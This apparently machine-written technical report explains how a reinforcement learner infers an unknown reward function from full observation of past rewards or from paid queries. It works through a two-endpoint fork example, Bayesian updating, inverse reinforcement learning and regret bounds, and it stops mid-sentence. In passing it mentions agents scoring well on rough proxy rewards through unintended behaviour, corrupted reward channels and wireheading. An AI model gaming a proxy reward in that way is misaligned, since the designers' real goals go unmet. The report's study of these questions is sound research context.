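# Reward Inference from Full Observation and from Single Queries

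## Reward functions, reward signals and what a learner may see

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent, whether an animal or a computer program, can learn to behave well from numbers that indicate how good or bad things are. Collins's encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the field to two sources. Psychologists such as Thorndike and Skinner taught cats and pigeons to open boxes and play games using only rewards and punishments, and from the 1950s mathematicians developed a general theory of sequential decisions. In the textbook version of that theory, a reward arrives after every step. When this doesn't happen, as in many real tasks, the learner has two main ways to find out what it should value. It may see the reward of every state it has passed through (full observation) or ask for the reward of one chosen state (a single query).

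Interest in scarce rewards within AI safety dates largely from 2016, and arose because careful human evaluation takes too long to supply at every step. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which miss a mess under the rug. The paper proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which began as a 2016 workshop paper, instead penalizes the agent each time it observes the reward. One of its examples is a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient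 outcomes that can only be measured with expensive medical tests. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) later pointed out that a program could need weeks of real-time play to learn one Atari game, which is too much for a person to give useful feedback on all of it.

### The standard model

Collins explains several of the basic terms using restaurants, and the example also works for the others. In it, someone has just moved to a town and eats out every evening.

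A *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for the decision, for example that the diner is at home and hungry, and that it is Monday. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do, such as walking next door or taking the bus across town. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next, and it may depend on chance, since the bus might not be running. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. It can also involve chance, such as going to the favourite restaurant on 90% of evenings and somewhere else on the other 10%.

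Each step also yields a *reward*, here the quality of the meal. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards, and it usually includes a *discount*, a factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a meal worth 10 two evenings from now counts for 8.1 tonight. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), say γ can be read as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. They also describe a small environment with three possible opening moves, where a different move is best depending on whether the agent plans five steps ahead, discounts at 0.9, or maximizes its long-run average reward. When a task divides into separate runs with a clear end, called *episodes*, the discount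 factor can be 1.

These pieces together make a *Markov decision process*. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, R, P, γ⟩: the states, the actions, the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount. "Markov" means the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If the diner is at home on Monday evening, how they got there doesn't matter. The outcome may still vary. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent takes the same action twice in the same state, earns 7 units the first time and 5 the second, and ends up in two different states.

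Kaelbling and colleagues favour *regret* as a measure because it judges the learning itself and not only the final policy. Regret is the reward an agent is expected to lose because it had to learn, compared with an agent that behaved optimally from the start. Suppose the best restaurant in town is worth 8 an evening, and a diner eats ten dinners at a place worth 5 before finding it. The regret is 30. A guarantee that the diner will eventually find the best restaurant does not account for this loss. When the agent is charged a fee to observe a reward, Krueger and colleagues add the fees to the regret, so asking too often increases regret, as does choosing badly.

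### When the reward function is unknown

The word "reward" can mean two things, which need not be separated in the standard model. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns each state (or each state and action) a number for how good it is. The *reward signal* is the stream of numbers the learner receives while acting. If a restaurant owner wants guests to enjoy their evening, their enjoyment belongs to the reward function, and the comment cards they leave are the signal. The cards are an imperfect record of enjoyment, since some guests leave none and others write something kind about a meal they disliked.

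In *value learning*, the agent does not know the reward function and must infer it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines a value learner as an agent that tries to bring about states of the world that are good according to a true utility function, which it must learn from its observations. On this view, the agent treats reward as evidence about what is good, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximize reward.

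*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how designers who write a reward function by hand tend to start with a rough proxy, find that the agent scores well on it through unintended behaviour, add a requirement, and repeat the process. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares the difficulty to recognising cats in video, where nobody can write the rule by hand but a system can learn it from labelled examples. But a training set might contain happy people, all rated highly, and no puppets that merely look happy, which leaves it unclear how to rate the puppets. Soares therefore wanted a system that could notice such an ambiguity and ask its operators about it. He worried that it might spend its first weeks asking about irrelevant details such as wind patterns and elevation, and ask whether brains matter only after the operators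 had lost interest.

The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* also uses the phrase in a broader sense, for the attempt to learn a utility function that captures everything humans care about, well enough for an AI system to exceed human performance by optimising it. This report needs only the narrow sense, in which the unknown may be as small as two numbers.

An agent that is unsure about the reward function can assign a probability to each candidate. These probabilities are its *prior* before it sees any evidence and its *posterior* after it takes the evidence into account. Kaelbling and colleagues give the simple case of a gambling machine that pays out with some fixed but unknown probability. If every value of that probability was equally plausible at first, the posterior chance that the next pull pays out is (w + 1)/(n + 2) after w payouts in n pulls. For example, it is 3/5 after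 two payouts in three pulls.

For reward functions, Everitt and Hutter use Bayes' rule in a form that is easy to follow. Suppose the agent sees reward r in state s. For each candidate function R,

$$P(R \mid s, r) = \frac{P(R)\,P(r \mid s, R)}{P(r \mid s)}$$

where P(r | s, R) is 1 if R assigns the number r to state s, and 0 if it does not. The denominator is the total prior probability of the candidates that fit. So the rule strikes out every function that disagrees with the observation and scales up the survivors until their probabilities again add to 1.

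Suppose the diner is sure that exactly one of three restaurants is good, and thinks each equally likely to be the one. A bad meal at one raises the probability that each of the others is good from 1/3 to 1/2, because the prior links the three. If the diner had instead treated each restaurant's quality as independent, the bad meal would have been evidence about that restaurant only. How much a learner can infer from a single observed reward therefore depends on the prior at least as much as on the observation. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as anything that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history of actions and observations, and they don't commit to a particular rule for doing so.

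### Feedback protocols

A learner can update only on rewards it sees. Leike and colleagues treat standard reinforcement learning as a special case of a broader setup in which a user communicates intentions to an agent through some protocol, such as giving demonstrations, comparing two stretches of behaviour, or supplying a number at every step. If we consider only numbers attached to states, we can define a *feedback protocol* by specifying which states' rewards the learner can see, when it can see them, and what penalty, if any, it incurs for seeing them.

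| Setting | Which rewards? | When? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | That of the current step | At once, at every step | None |
| Full observation | Those of all states visited so far | From the visit onwards | None |
| Current-state query | That of the state the learner is in, if it asks | Only during the visit | c per query |
| Any-state query | That of any past, distant or hypothetical state, if it asks | At any time, even before acting | c per query, or a fixed budget |
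| Never-seen rewards | None, or none for certain states | Never | Not for sale |

Standard reinforcement learning and full observation give a learner almost the same data. A standard agent that is rewarded at every step and remembers those rewards has the reward of every state it has visited. Under full observation, the learner uses this record as evidence about a reward function that also covers states it has not visited.

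Only a current-state query requires the learner to go to the state before asking, which may mean passing up something better. Krueger and colleagues limited active reinforcement learning to current-state queries that are answered immediately, and left questions about past or hypothetical states for later work. They chose this restriction because a person on the spot may notice things missing from the agent's description of the state and can take them into account when rating it. Someone asked about a hypothetical state has only the description.

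Reward queries can be limited by a *query cost* or a budget. Krueger and colleagues give each query a cost c, in the same units as reward, so the agent has to decide whether a query is worth making. More recent work tends to set a budget, so the agent only has to decide which queries to make. In *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), by Chaudhari and colleagues, the learner has a fixed set of recorded experience and can have at most B states labelled with their rewards before it works out a policy. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) keeps that budget and uses the labels to train a *reward model*, a learned estimate of the reward function that can score unlabelled states. For language models, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) allows true labels for at most a fraction p of the training prompts and guesses the other labels from the model's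 own answers.

### Hidden rewards and hidden states

"Full observation" here refers to seeing the rewards, not the full state of the environment. An agent can have either one without the other. A robot in a dark warehouse may be unable to detect its location but still receive an accurate score for every parcel it delivers. A chess program sees the entire board but doesn't observe its reward unless someone reports the result. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, note that theory has traditionally addressed only the robot's problem. Its "partially observable" models hide parts of the state but assume that the agent always sees its rewards.

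A reward still counts when the agent cannot see it. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer sees the rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin at one end and a large one at the other. The agent can see a coin's reward only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. If the agent values future rewards enough, the best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, since it receives the reward whether or not it sees it. But the agent must still learn which coin is the large one.

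A hidden reward is also different from a reward of zero. The field calls rewards *sparse* when almost every step yields zero and the rare useful reward is hard to find, as happens in many hard problems. A learner that sees a zero still learns that the step earned nothing. When the reward is hidden, the learner knows no more about it than before, like a diner who tries a restaurant but can't taste the food. In the extreme case, the learner never sees any reward, and *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such a problem "hopeless".

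### The fork

A small example, the fork, allows a numerical comparison of these protocols. In each episode the learner starts at a start state, walks along a corridor with no turnings, and at the far end chooses one of two endpoints, L or R, where the episode stops. Each endpoint is worth 1 or 0 with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The two values are drawn once, before the first episode, and stay fixed for all 10 episodes. The learner's moves always succeed, and the discount is 1. The learner knows everything about the setup, including the odds, except the two values.

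The corridor may have its own rewards, but the totals exclude them because every policy collects them. The design is a reduced version of Krueger and colleagues' "long-Y" environment, in which only the two states at the far end are worth querying, because the agent must visit all the others whatever it chooses.

There are four possible reward functions, each with prior probability 1/4: both endpoints are good, only L is, only R is, or neither is. An agent that knows the rewards from the start walks to a good endpoint whenever there is one. It earns 1 per episode in three cases out of four, so over 10 episodes it expects

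$$10 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 7.5.$$

An agent that never learns anything has no reason to prefer either endpoint. Whichever it picks is worth 1 with probability 1/2, and it expects

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 5.$$

Its policy affects only the spread around this average. If it always goes to L, it ends with either 10 or 0. If it alternates, it ends with 10, 5 or 0, and the average is still 5.

The regret of the agent that always goes to L is 10 when only R is good and zero in the other three cases, including the one where both endpoints are worthless, because knowing that would not have helped. Osband and Van Roy, in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016), call the average of regret over the prior the Bayesian regret. Here it is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5, which equals the gap between the two baselines. Evidence about the endpoints can therefore raise the learner's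 expected total reward over the 10 episodes by at most 2.5, before subtracting any fees for queries.

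## Full observation: inferring the reward function from every past reward

On the fork, a learner that never finds out what the endpoints are worth expects 5, and one that knows from the start expects 7.5. With full observation, a learner can close most of that gap by applying Bayes' rule to its whole record of visits and rewards.

### From the record to a posterior

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, write the record, or *history*, after n steps as

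$$h_n = s_0\, r_0\, a_1\, s_1\, r_1 \dots a_n\, s_n\, r_n$$

The agent starts in state s₀ and sees its reward r₀, takes action a₁, arrives in s₁, sees r₁, and so on. If R is the true reward function, the probability of the whole history is a product:

$$P(h_n \mid R) = P(s_0)\,P(r_0 \mid s_0, R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1})\,P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, a_i)\,P(r_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Each step contributes three factors: the chance that the agent's policy π picks the action, the chance that the action leads to the next state, and the chance that this state pays the reward the agent saw. Only the last one depends on R. The policy reacts to rewards that are already in the history, so its factor is the same for every candidate reward function. So is the transition factor, provided the agent's prior doesn't link the way the world moves to what is good in it. Both therefore cancel in Bayes' rule, which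 leaves

$$P(R \mid h_n) \propto P(R)\prod_{i=0}^{n} P(r_i \mid s_i, R)$$

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs scaling so that the probabilities add to 1.

When rewards are exact, a candidate reward function remains possible only if it matches every observed reward. The order of the visits doesn't matter, and a second visit to the same state adds nothing. The learner's choices aren't evidence about the reward function either. For example, a diner who eats at the same restaurant every Friday learns about it from the meals, and the habit adds no information.

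With noisy rewards, the factors lie between 0 and 1, so candidates lose probability gradually and repeat visits become useful. Suppose a good restaurant serves a good meal on 80% of evenings, a bad restaurant does so on 20%, and the diner starts with even odds that the restaurant is good. Each good meal multiplies those odds by four, and each bad meal divides them by four. After three good meals and one bad one, the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

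*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, lists the usual priors for such cases. For rewards of 0 or 1, the prior is a Beta distribution, the family behind the (w + 1)/(n + 2) rule for the gambling machine. For rewards that can take several fixed values, it is a Dirichlet distribution. For rewards on a continuous scale, a common assumption is bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise around an unknown mean. Uncertainty about that mean is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes about four times as many visits.

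### Unvisited states

An exact record of past rewards determines the reward of every state in it. For any other state, the learner has only what its prior implies. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data of various kinds can determine about a reward function. Several of their results include what they call a mask of unreachable transitions, meaning that two reward functions fit all the data equally well if they differ only on transitions the agent can never make.

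Their results also show why it helps to see rewards state by state. A learner that sees only the total for each episode cannot tell where in the episode the reward arose. On the fork, adding 1 to the reward of the last corridor state and subtracting 1 from both endpoints would leave every total the same. Under full observation, the learner sees the corridor's reward separately, so it can tell the two reward functions apart.

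To say anything about an unvisited state, the learner must assume that rewards resemble one another in some way. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, give the update for Gaussian rewards in a *bandit*, a problem with one state and several actions, or "arms", to choose from. After n pulls, the learner's mean estimates μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds its uncertainties and the links between them, are

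$$\Sigma_n = \left(\Sigma_0^{-1} + \alpha^{-2} H_n\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_n = \Sigma_n\left(\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0 + \alpha^{-2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, e_{a_i}\right)$$

Here α² is the noise variance, H is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the number of pulls of each arm, and e is a vector with a 1 in the position of the arm pulled and zeros elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries of Σ₀ represent how similar the learner expects the arms to be.

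For example, suppose two restaurants have the same owner. The diner scores meals relative to the town's average and starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1 for each restaurant, a correlation of 0.8 between them, and a noise variance of 1. The diner then eats one meal at the first restaurant and scores it 2. The estimate for that restaurant rises to 1, and the estimate for the second, where the diner has never eaten, rises to 0.8. If the correlation were zero, the second estimate would stay at 0.

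The variance for the second restaurant falls from 1 to 0.68 after that meal, but it cannot fall below 0.36 however often the diner returns to the first. The assumption may also be wrong. If the owner hired a good chef for one restaurant and a bad one for the other, meals at the first will never reveal the difference. The survey describes a similar approach for continuous problems, which uses a Gaussian process to infer the rewards of unvisited states from those of visited ones, typically with a prior under which nearby states have similar rewards.

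### The fork under full observation

On the fork, the endpoints are independent, so a visit to one is no evidence about the other. The best the learner can do is to try L in the first episode, stay with it if it pays 1, and otherwise switch to R for the remaining nine. With probability 1/2, L pays 1 and the learner earns 10. With probability 1/2, L pays 0 and the learner makes nine trips to an endpoint worth 1/2 on average, which gives 4.5. The expected total is

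$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4.5 = 7.25.$$

The learner therefore earns 0.25 less total reward on average than it would with full knowledge. The whole loss comes from one of the four possible reward functions, the one where only R is good. This case has probability 1/4, and in it the learner loses a reward of 1 by wasting its first trip. The average loss would still be 0.25 with 10,000 episodes. No learner that has to visit an endpoint to see its reward can do better, because the first trip is a blind choice with an expected reward of 1/2 and later trips cannot average more than 3/4.

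If L gives a reward of 1, two reward functions remain possible, one where both endpoints are good and one where only L is. The learner never goes to R, so it never finds out which is correct. It can therefore act optimally in every episode without learning the reward at R.

A standard reinforcement learner has the same data and can also reach 7.25. It doesn't need to represent a reward function to do so. Many algorithms store *action values* instead. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. *Q-learning*, a widely used algorithm, adjusts this number after each step:

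$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new reward plus the value of the next state s′. In the fork example, the agent has one estimate for L and one for R, both starting at 0.5, and η is 1. If the agent always picks the option with the higher estimate and breaks the first tie in favour of L, it makes the same useful choices as the Bayesian learner. The estimate for L falls below 0.5 after a reward of 0, so the agent switches to R, but rises to 1 after a reward of 1, so the agent stays with L.

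### What an explicit reward function adds

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, divides the field into methods that learn values, methods that adjust a policy directly, and methods that learn a model of the environment. Only the last group has much use for an explicit reward function, because an agent that plans with a model has to score states it has predicted but not visited. Such planning can greatly reduce the real experience an agent needs. Dreamer 4, from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), practised inside a learned model of Minecraft and became the first agent to obtain diamonds there purely from recorded play. It outperformed an earlier offline agent while using a hundredth of the data.

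An explicit reward function also helps when the task or the environment changes. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains *successor features*, which separate what a policy leads to from how good that is. The agent stores the discounted amount of each feature it expects to encounter under a policy. To find the policy's value, it multiplies each amount by a weight that represents the reward for that feature, then adds the results. Suppose a diner's usual routine yields 20 units of good food and 5 of noise. With weights of 1 and −1, the routine is worth 15. If the diner starts to mind noise three times as much, the routine is worth 5. The diner can calculate this from the stored amounts, but an agent that had stored only the total of 15 would have to learn the new value from scratch. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses a related representation, which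 an agent can also carry from task to task "by changing only the reward".

Changes in the environment cause a similar problem for stored action values. Suppose the bus takes the diner to a night market worth 10 half the time and to a closed street worth 0 otherwise. The value of taking the bus is 5, the same as if both places were worth 5. Now the timetable changes and the bus always goes to the market. A diner with a record of both places knows that the ride is now worth 10, but a diner who kept only the action value cannot tell whether it is worth 10 or still 5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transitions have changed, the reward functions that fit the old action values allow any expected reward. The theorem assumes that reward can depend on where an action leads, as it does here, and does not apply to rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

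A posterior over reward functions also records how unsure the learner is. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) defines a mean reward function, which averages the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. An endpoint that is certainly worth 0.5 and one that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 have the same mean, so a learner that stores only the average can't tell them apart. But the uncertain one is more attractive if the learner has time left. Over nine episodes, the certain endpoint yields 4.5. If the learner tries the uncertain one first and falls back on the certain one after a 0, it expects 0.5 + 8 × 0.75 = 6.5. Exact calculations of this kind take a lot of computation in larger problems, because the learner has to plan over every belief it might come to hold, and there may be infinitely many.

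### Reward as goal and reward as evidence

Two agents can read the same history and use it for different purposes. Everitt and colleagues define both. Let b(μ) be an agent's probability that it is in environment μ. Write Ĝ for the total reward the agent expects to observe if it follows policy π there, and Ġ for the total true reward. The two agents choose

$$\pi^{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} b(\mu)\,\hat{G}(\mu,\pi), \qquad \pi^{\text{evidence}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu} b(\mu)\,\dot{G}(\mu,\pi)$$

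The first is an ordinary reinforcement learner, with reward as its goal, and the second is a value learner, with reward as its evidence.

When both agents know that the signal is accurate, they behave the same way. In every environment they consider possible, the observed reward equals the true reward in every state, so Ĝ and Ġ are equal for every policy and the same policies maximize both. On the fork, both agents try L first, switch if it gives a reward of 0, and expect 7.25.

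Everitt and Hutter prove that a value learner making a single decision ranks actions just as the ordinary learner does if it assumes every reward it sees is correct. Once it sees reward r in state s, it keeps only the candidate reward functions that assign r to s, so its estimate of the true value of s is exactly r, even if the signal is false. Treating reward as evidence is therefore not enough to make the two agents behave differently. The value learner's prior or its choice of actions must also allow for the signal being wrong.

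### Does full observation make reward inference trivial?

Theorists often treat the reward function as the easy part of the problem and assume that the learner knows it. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this assumption and says that an extension to unknown, noisy rewards "poses no real difficulty". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes it for simplicity when introducing one of its main algorithms. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, most work on Bayesian agents that learn a model also assumes a known reward function, on the grounds that designers can usually set it from their knowledge of the task, whereas the dynamics are often hard to specify in advance.

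This is fair when the goal is low regret in one fixed environment. The agent has to take an action many times to learn where it tends to lead, and under full observation it also observes a reward each time. Estimating one average reward is no harder than estimating the probabilities of all the possible next states. The agent can also ignore states it has good reason never to visit.

The claim fails when the learner needs the reward function after the environment changes. Suppose that after the tenth episode on the fork, with one episode left, a landslide blocks the path to L and opens a path to a third endpoint, M, which everyone knows is worth 0.6. A learner that found L good has never seen R, so it still gives R an even chance of being good and goes to M for 0.6. An agent that knew the reward function would go to R when R is good and to M otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5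 × 0.6 = 0.8. A learner that had found L worthless would also expect 0.8, because it would have spent the other nine episodes at R and would know R's value.

In this example, a single trip to R would have settled the question. In larger problems, the new environment may consist mostly of states the learner could never have reached before. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantees are possible in that case, and that the learned reward function will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in assumptions. How much this matters depends on whether the learner will stay in the environment where it gathered its record.

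### An outsider who sees only behaviour

A learner under full observation is still in a much better position than someone who only watches it act. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who sees a learner's states and actions but never its rewards. One example is a film recommendation system whose user is still finding out which genres they like. Most earlier work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from behaviour, assumes that the person already acts almost optimally. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) dropped that assumption for bandits, and the 2026 paper extends the problem to environments with many states.

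When the outsider applies Bayes' rule, it lacks the reward factors from the history, and the policy factors no longer cancel, because the learner's actions depend on rewards that the outsider cannot see. Its only evidence is the learner's actions, so it needs a theory of how the learner chooses. Suppose the outsider knows the learner's rule on the fork. If it sees ten trips to L, it can conclude that L is good. If it sees one trip to L and nine to R, it can conclude that L is worthless. The learner has by then seen R's reward nine times, but the outsider must still give R an even chance of being good, because the learner would have kept choosing R either way.

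Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. A *no-regret* learner has total regret of at most f(T) after T steps, where f(T) grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A *Boltzmann* learner picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is its current estimate of the action's reward and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. Its estimates approach the true rewards over time. The outsider issues a new estimate of the reward function at every step, and its errors add up. The results depend on how much it has to get right:

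| What the outsider must recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible, with a total loss of at most 1 + f(T) | Open, but follows if the conjecture below holds |
| The choice probabilities that the true rewards imply | Impossible in general | Conjectured to be possible |
| The size of every reward | Impossible in general | Possible once the learner has tried every action |

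The positive result for no-regret learners has a short proof. At each step, the outsider predicts that the learner's previous action is worth 1 and every other action 0. Anyone who acts on this prediction copies the learner one step behind, so they lose what the learner loses plus at most 1 for the first step. With several states, the same method gives a loss of at most the number of states plus f(T). This is imitation expressed as a reward function, and it contains no information about how good the other actions are.

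The impossibility results rest on an equally simple case, in which a learner happens to pick the best action first and never tries another. Its behaviour is consistent with both a world where all actions are equally good and one where only the chosen action gives any reward. In at least one of these worlds, the outsider's predictions will be wrong by a fixed amount at every step, so its total error grows in proportion to T.

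A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it keeps trying every action. The outsider counts how often the learner chooses each action and takes logarithms of the frequencies. If the learner picks one action 73% of the time and the other 27%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1, so the rewards differ by about 1/β. The method recovers only differences between rewards, so it fixes their sum to determine the individual values. If the learner's own errors add up no faster than √T, the outsider's add up to roughly √(T log T), and the average error shrinks towards zero. The bound becomes weak when the learner rarely chooses some action. With a fixed β, the learner also goes on choosing worse actions at a steady rate, so its regret keeps growing.

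Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had earlier quantified this trade-off for bandits in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. If the learner pulls a suboptimal arm n times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n) for that arm's reward. This limit holds even for an observer who sees the noisy rewards, so it applies under full observation too. Good learners rarely pull suboptimal arms, often only about log T times in T rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers the limit by a factor of only 1.4.

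The outsider can do far worse than this limit. Guo and colleagues describe a learner that pulls arms at random for a set period and then commits to the one with the highest average reward. With two arms and 100 trial pulls, the learner gets about 50 rewards from each arm and can estimate each arm's average to within about 0.07. The outsider sees only the random pulls and the final choice, and can tell which arm had the higher average but not by how much.

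In Petriconi and colleagues' easier version of the problem, the outsider only has to recover what the learner believes about the rewards, whether or not those beliefs are true. The formula for Σ contains the number of pulls but no rewards, so an outsider who knows the learner's prior and the noise level can compute how uncertain the learner is about every arm. The learner's mean estimates do depend on the rewards, but for a family of learners that choose at random according to their beliefs, the outsider can work out the differences between these estimates from the choice probabilities. This works best while the learner is still exploring. Once it picks one arm almost every time, very different beliefs produce nearly the same behaviour, so a small error about the probabilities leads to a large error about the rewards.

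## Paying to see the reward of the current state

In *active reinforcement learning*, as Krueger and colleagues define it, the learner chooses an action at each step and decides whether to pay the query cost c to see the reward that follows. Rewards it doesn't see still count, so its total after T steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t - c\,q_t\right)$$

where q is 1 on steps where it queries and 0 on the others.

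*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap treatments, where having doctors judge whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments' average results are almost the same. At some point another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, but an ordinary bandit algorithm cannot detect this because the problem it solves doesn't include the price of evaluation.

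*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) studies a related bandit problem in which the learner can observe any number of arms in each round by paying c per arm, rather than being limited to querying the current state.

### One query on the fork

Suppose the learner on the fork goes to L in the first episode and pays to see the reward there. It then makes the same choices as under full observation, so its expected reward is 7.25 − c, the full-observation value minus one fee.

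A learner that never queries expects 5, so querying is worthwhile only if c is below 2.25. A learner that queries expects 6.25 if c = 1, but only 4.25 if c = 3.

The figure of 2.25 is the query's *value of information*, the expected gain in future reward from learning something before deciding. Other queries on the fork have no value because they cannot change the learner's choices. Every policy goes through the corridor, so knowing its rewards makes no difference. Querying R makes no difference once the learner knows L's reward, because if that reward is 0, the learner will go to R from then on anyway, since R cannot be worse, and if it is 1, the learner has no reason to switch to R, which cannot be better.

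A query at L improves only the episodes after it, each by 1/4 on average, so with H episodes left, including the current one, its expected benefit is (H − 1)/4. Each episode of delay reduces this benefit by 1/4, and a query in the last episode has no benefit. With c = 1, the benefit exceeds the query cost only while at least six episodes remain.

### Regret when looking costs money

The fork needs only one query because its rewards are exact. With noisy rewards, the learner may have to pay many times to find out which option is better. For a bandit with n rounds, Krueger and colleagues define the regret as

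$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right]$$

where μ* is the mean reward of the best arm, R is the reward in round t, and Q is 1 if the learner queries in that round. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and a query costs 0.5. A learner that pulls the worse arm once and queries three times has an expected regret of 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1.

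The fee changes how fast worst-case regret grows with n. Let the means of two arms differ by Δ. The noise in an average of m rewards is proportional to 1/√m, so the learner needs to see roughly 1/Δ² rewards to tell which arm is better. If it commits to the wrong arm, it loses nΔ.

In an ordinary bandit, each exploratory pull costs at most Δ, so finding out costs about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. The hardest gap is the one where finding out costs as much as committing to the wrong arm:

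$$\frac{1}{\Delta} = n\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = n^{-1/2}, \quad \text{regret} \approx n^{1/2}.$$

When each look costs c, the learner pays the full fee however close the arms are, so finding out costs about c/Δ²:

$$\frac{c}{\Delta^2} = n\Delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}, \quad \text{regret} \approx c^{1/3}n^{2/3}.$$

With a million rounds and c = 1, the worst-case regret is therefore on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary bandit. The hardest gap is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the ordinary bandit. When the gap is smaller than 0.01, the learner does better to pick an arm and accept that it may be the wrong one.

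### Partial monitoring

Krueger and colleagues took the n^(2/3) rate from the theory of *partial monitoring*, which studies repeated games where the learner's feedback need not reveal its loss. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, show that nearly all such games with two possible outcomes fall into four classes:

| Class | Worst-case regret over T rounds | When it arises |
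|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is at least as good as every other, whatever happens |
| Easy | About √T | The learner can get the information it needs from actions that are sometimes the best choice |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | The learner has to take an action that is never the best choice |
| Hopeless | T | No action gives the information |

An orchard owner selling apples plays an easy game. The owner can taste an apple, which reveals whether it is rotten but makes it unsellable. Selling a rotten apple or tasting a healthy one incurs a loss of 1. Tasting a rotten apple incurs no loss, so tasting is sometimes both informative and the right action.

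A spam filter that can request labels loses 1 for each email it misclassifies and 1 for each label it requests. Requesting a label is therefore never better than guessing, except for the information it provides. Active bandits have the same structure, because pulling an arm and querying its reward always yields c less than pulling the same arm without querying.

The two-outcome theorem doesn't cover a bandit with several random arms, but *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives a version for any finite number of outcomes. Neither result shows how regret depends on c. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) proved that no algorithm can achieve worst-case regret of lower order than c^(1/3)T^(2/3). In their proof, each arm is a coin that gives a reward of 1 for heads. One coin lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2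 and the others are fair. If the learner observes n flips, the probability of anything it does differs by at most ε√n from what it would be if all the coins were fair.

If ε = (c/T)^(1/3), this change stays small until n reaches about (T/c)^(2/3). A learner that buys far fewer looks will often miss the better coin and lose ε/2 per round, while one that buys that many pays c(T/c)^(2/3) in fees. Either way, the total is on the order of c^(1/3)T^(2/3).

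These are worst cases, in which the gap shrinks as the number of rounds grows. For a fixed set of arms, regret can grow much more slowly, in proportion to log T. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, show that when the arms are independent, an arm that falls short of the best by Δ contributes an amount proportional to

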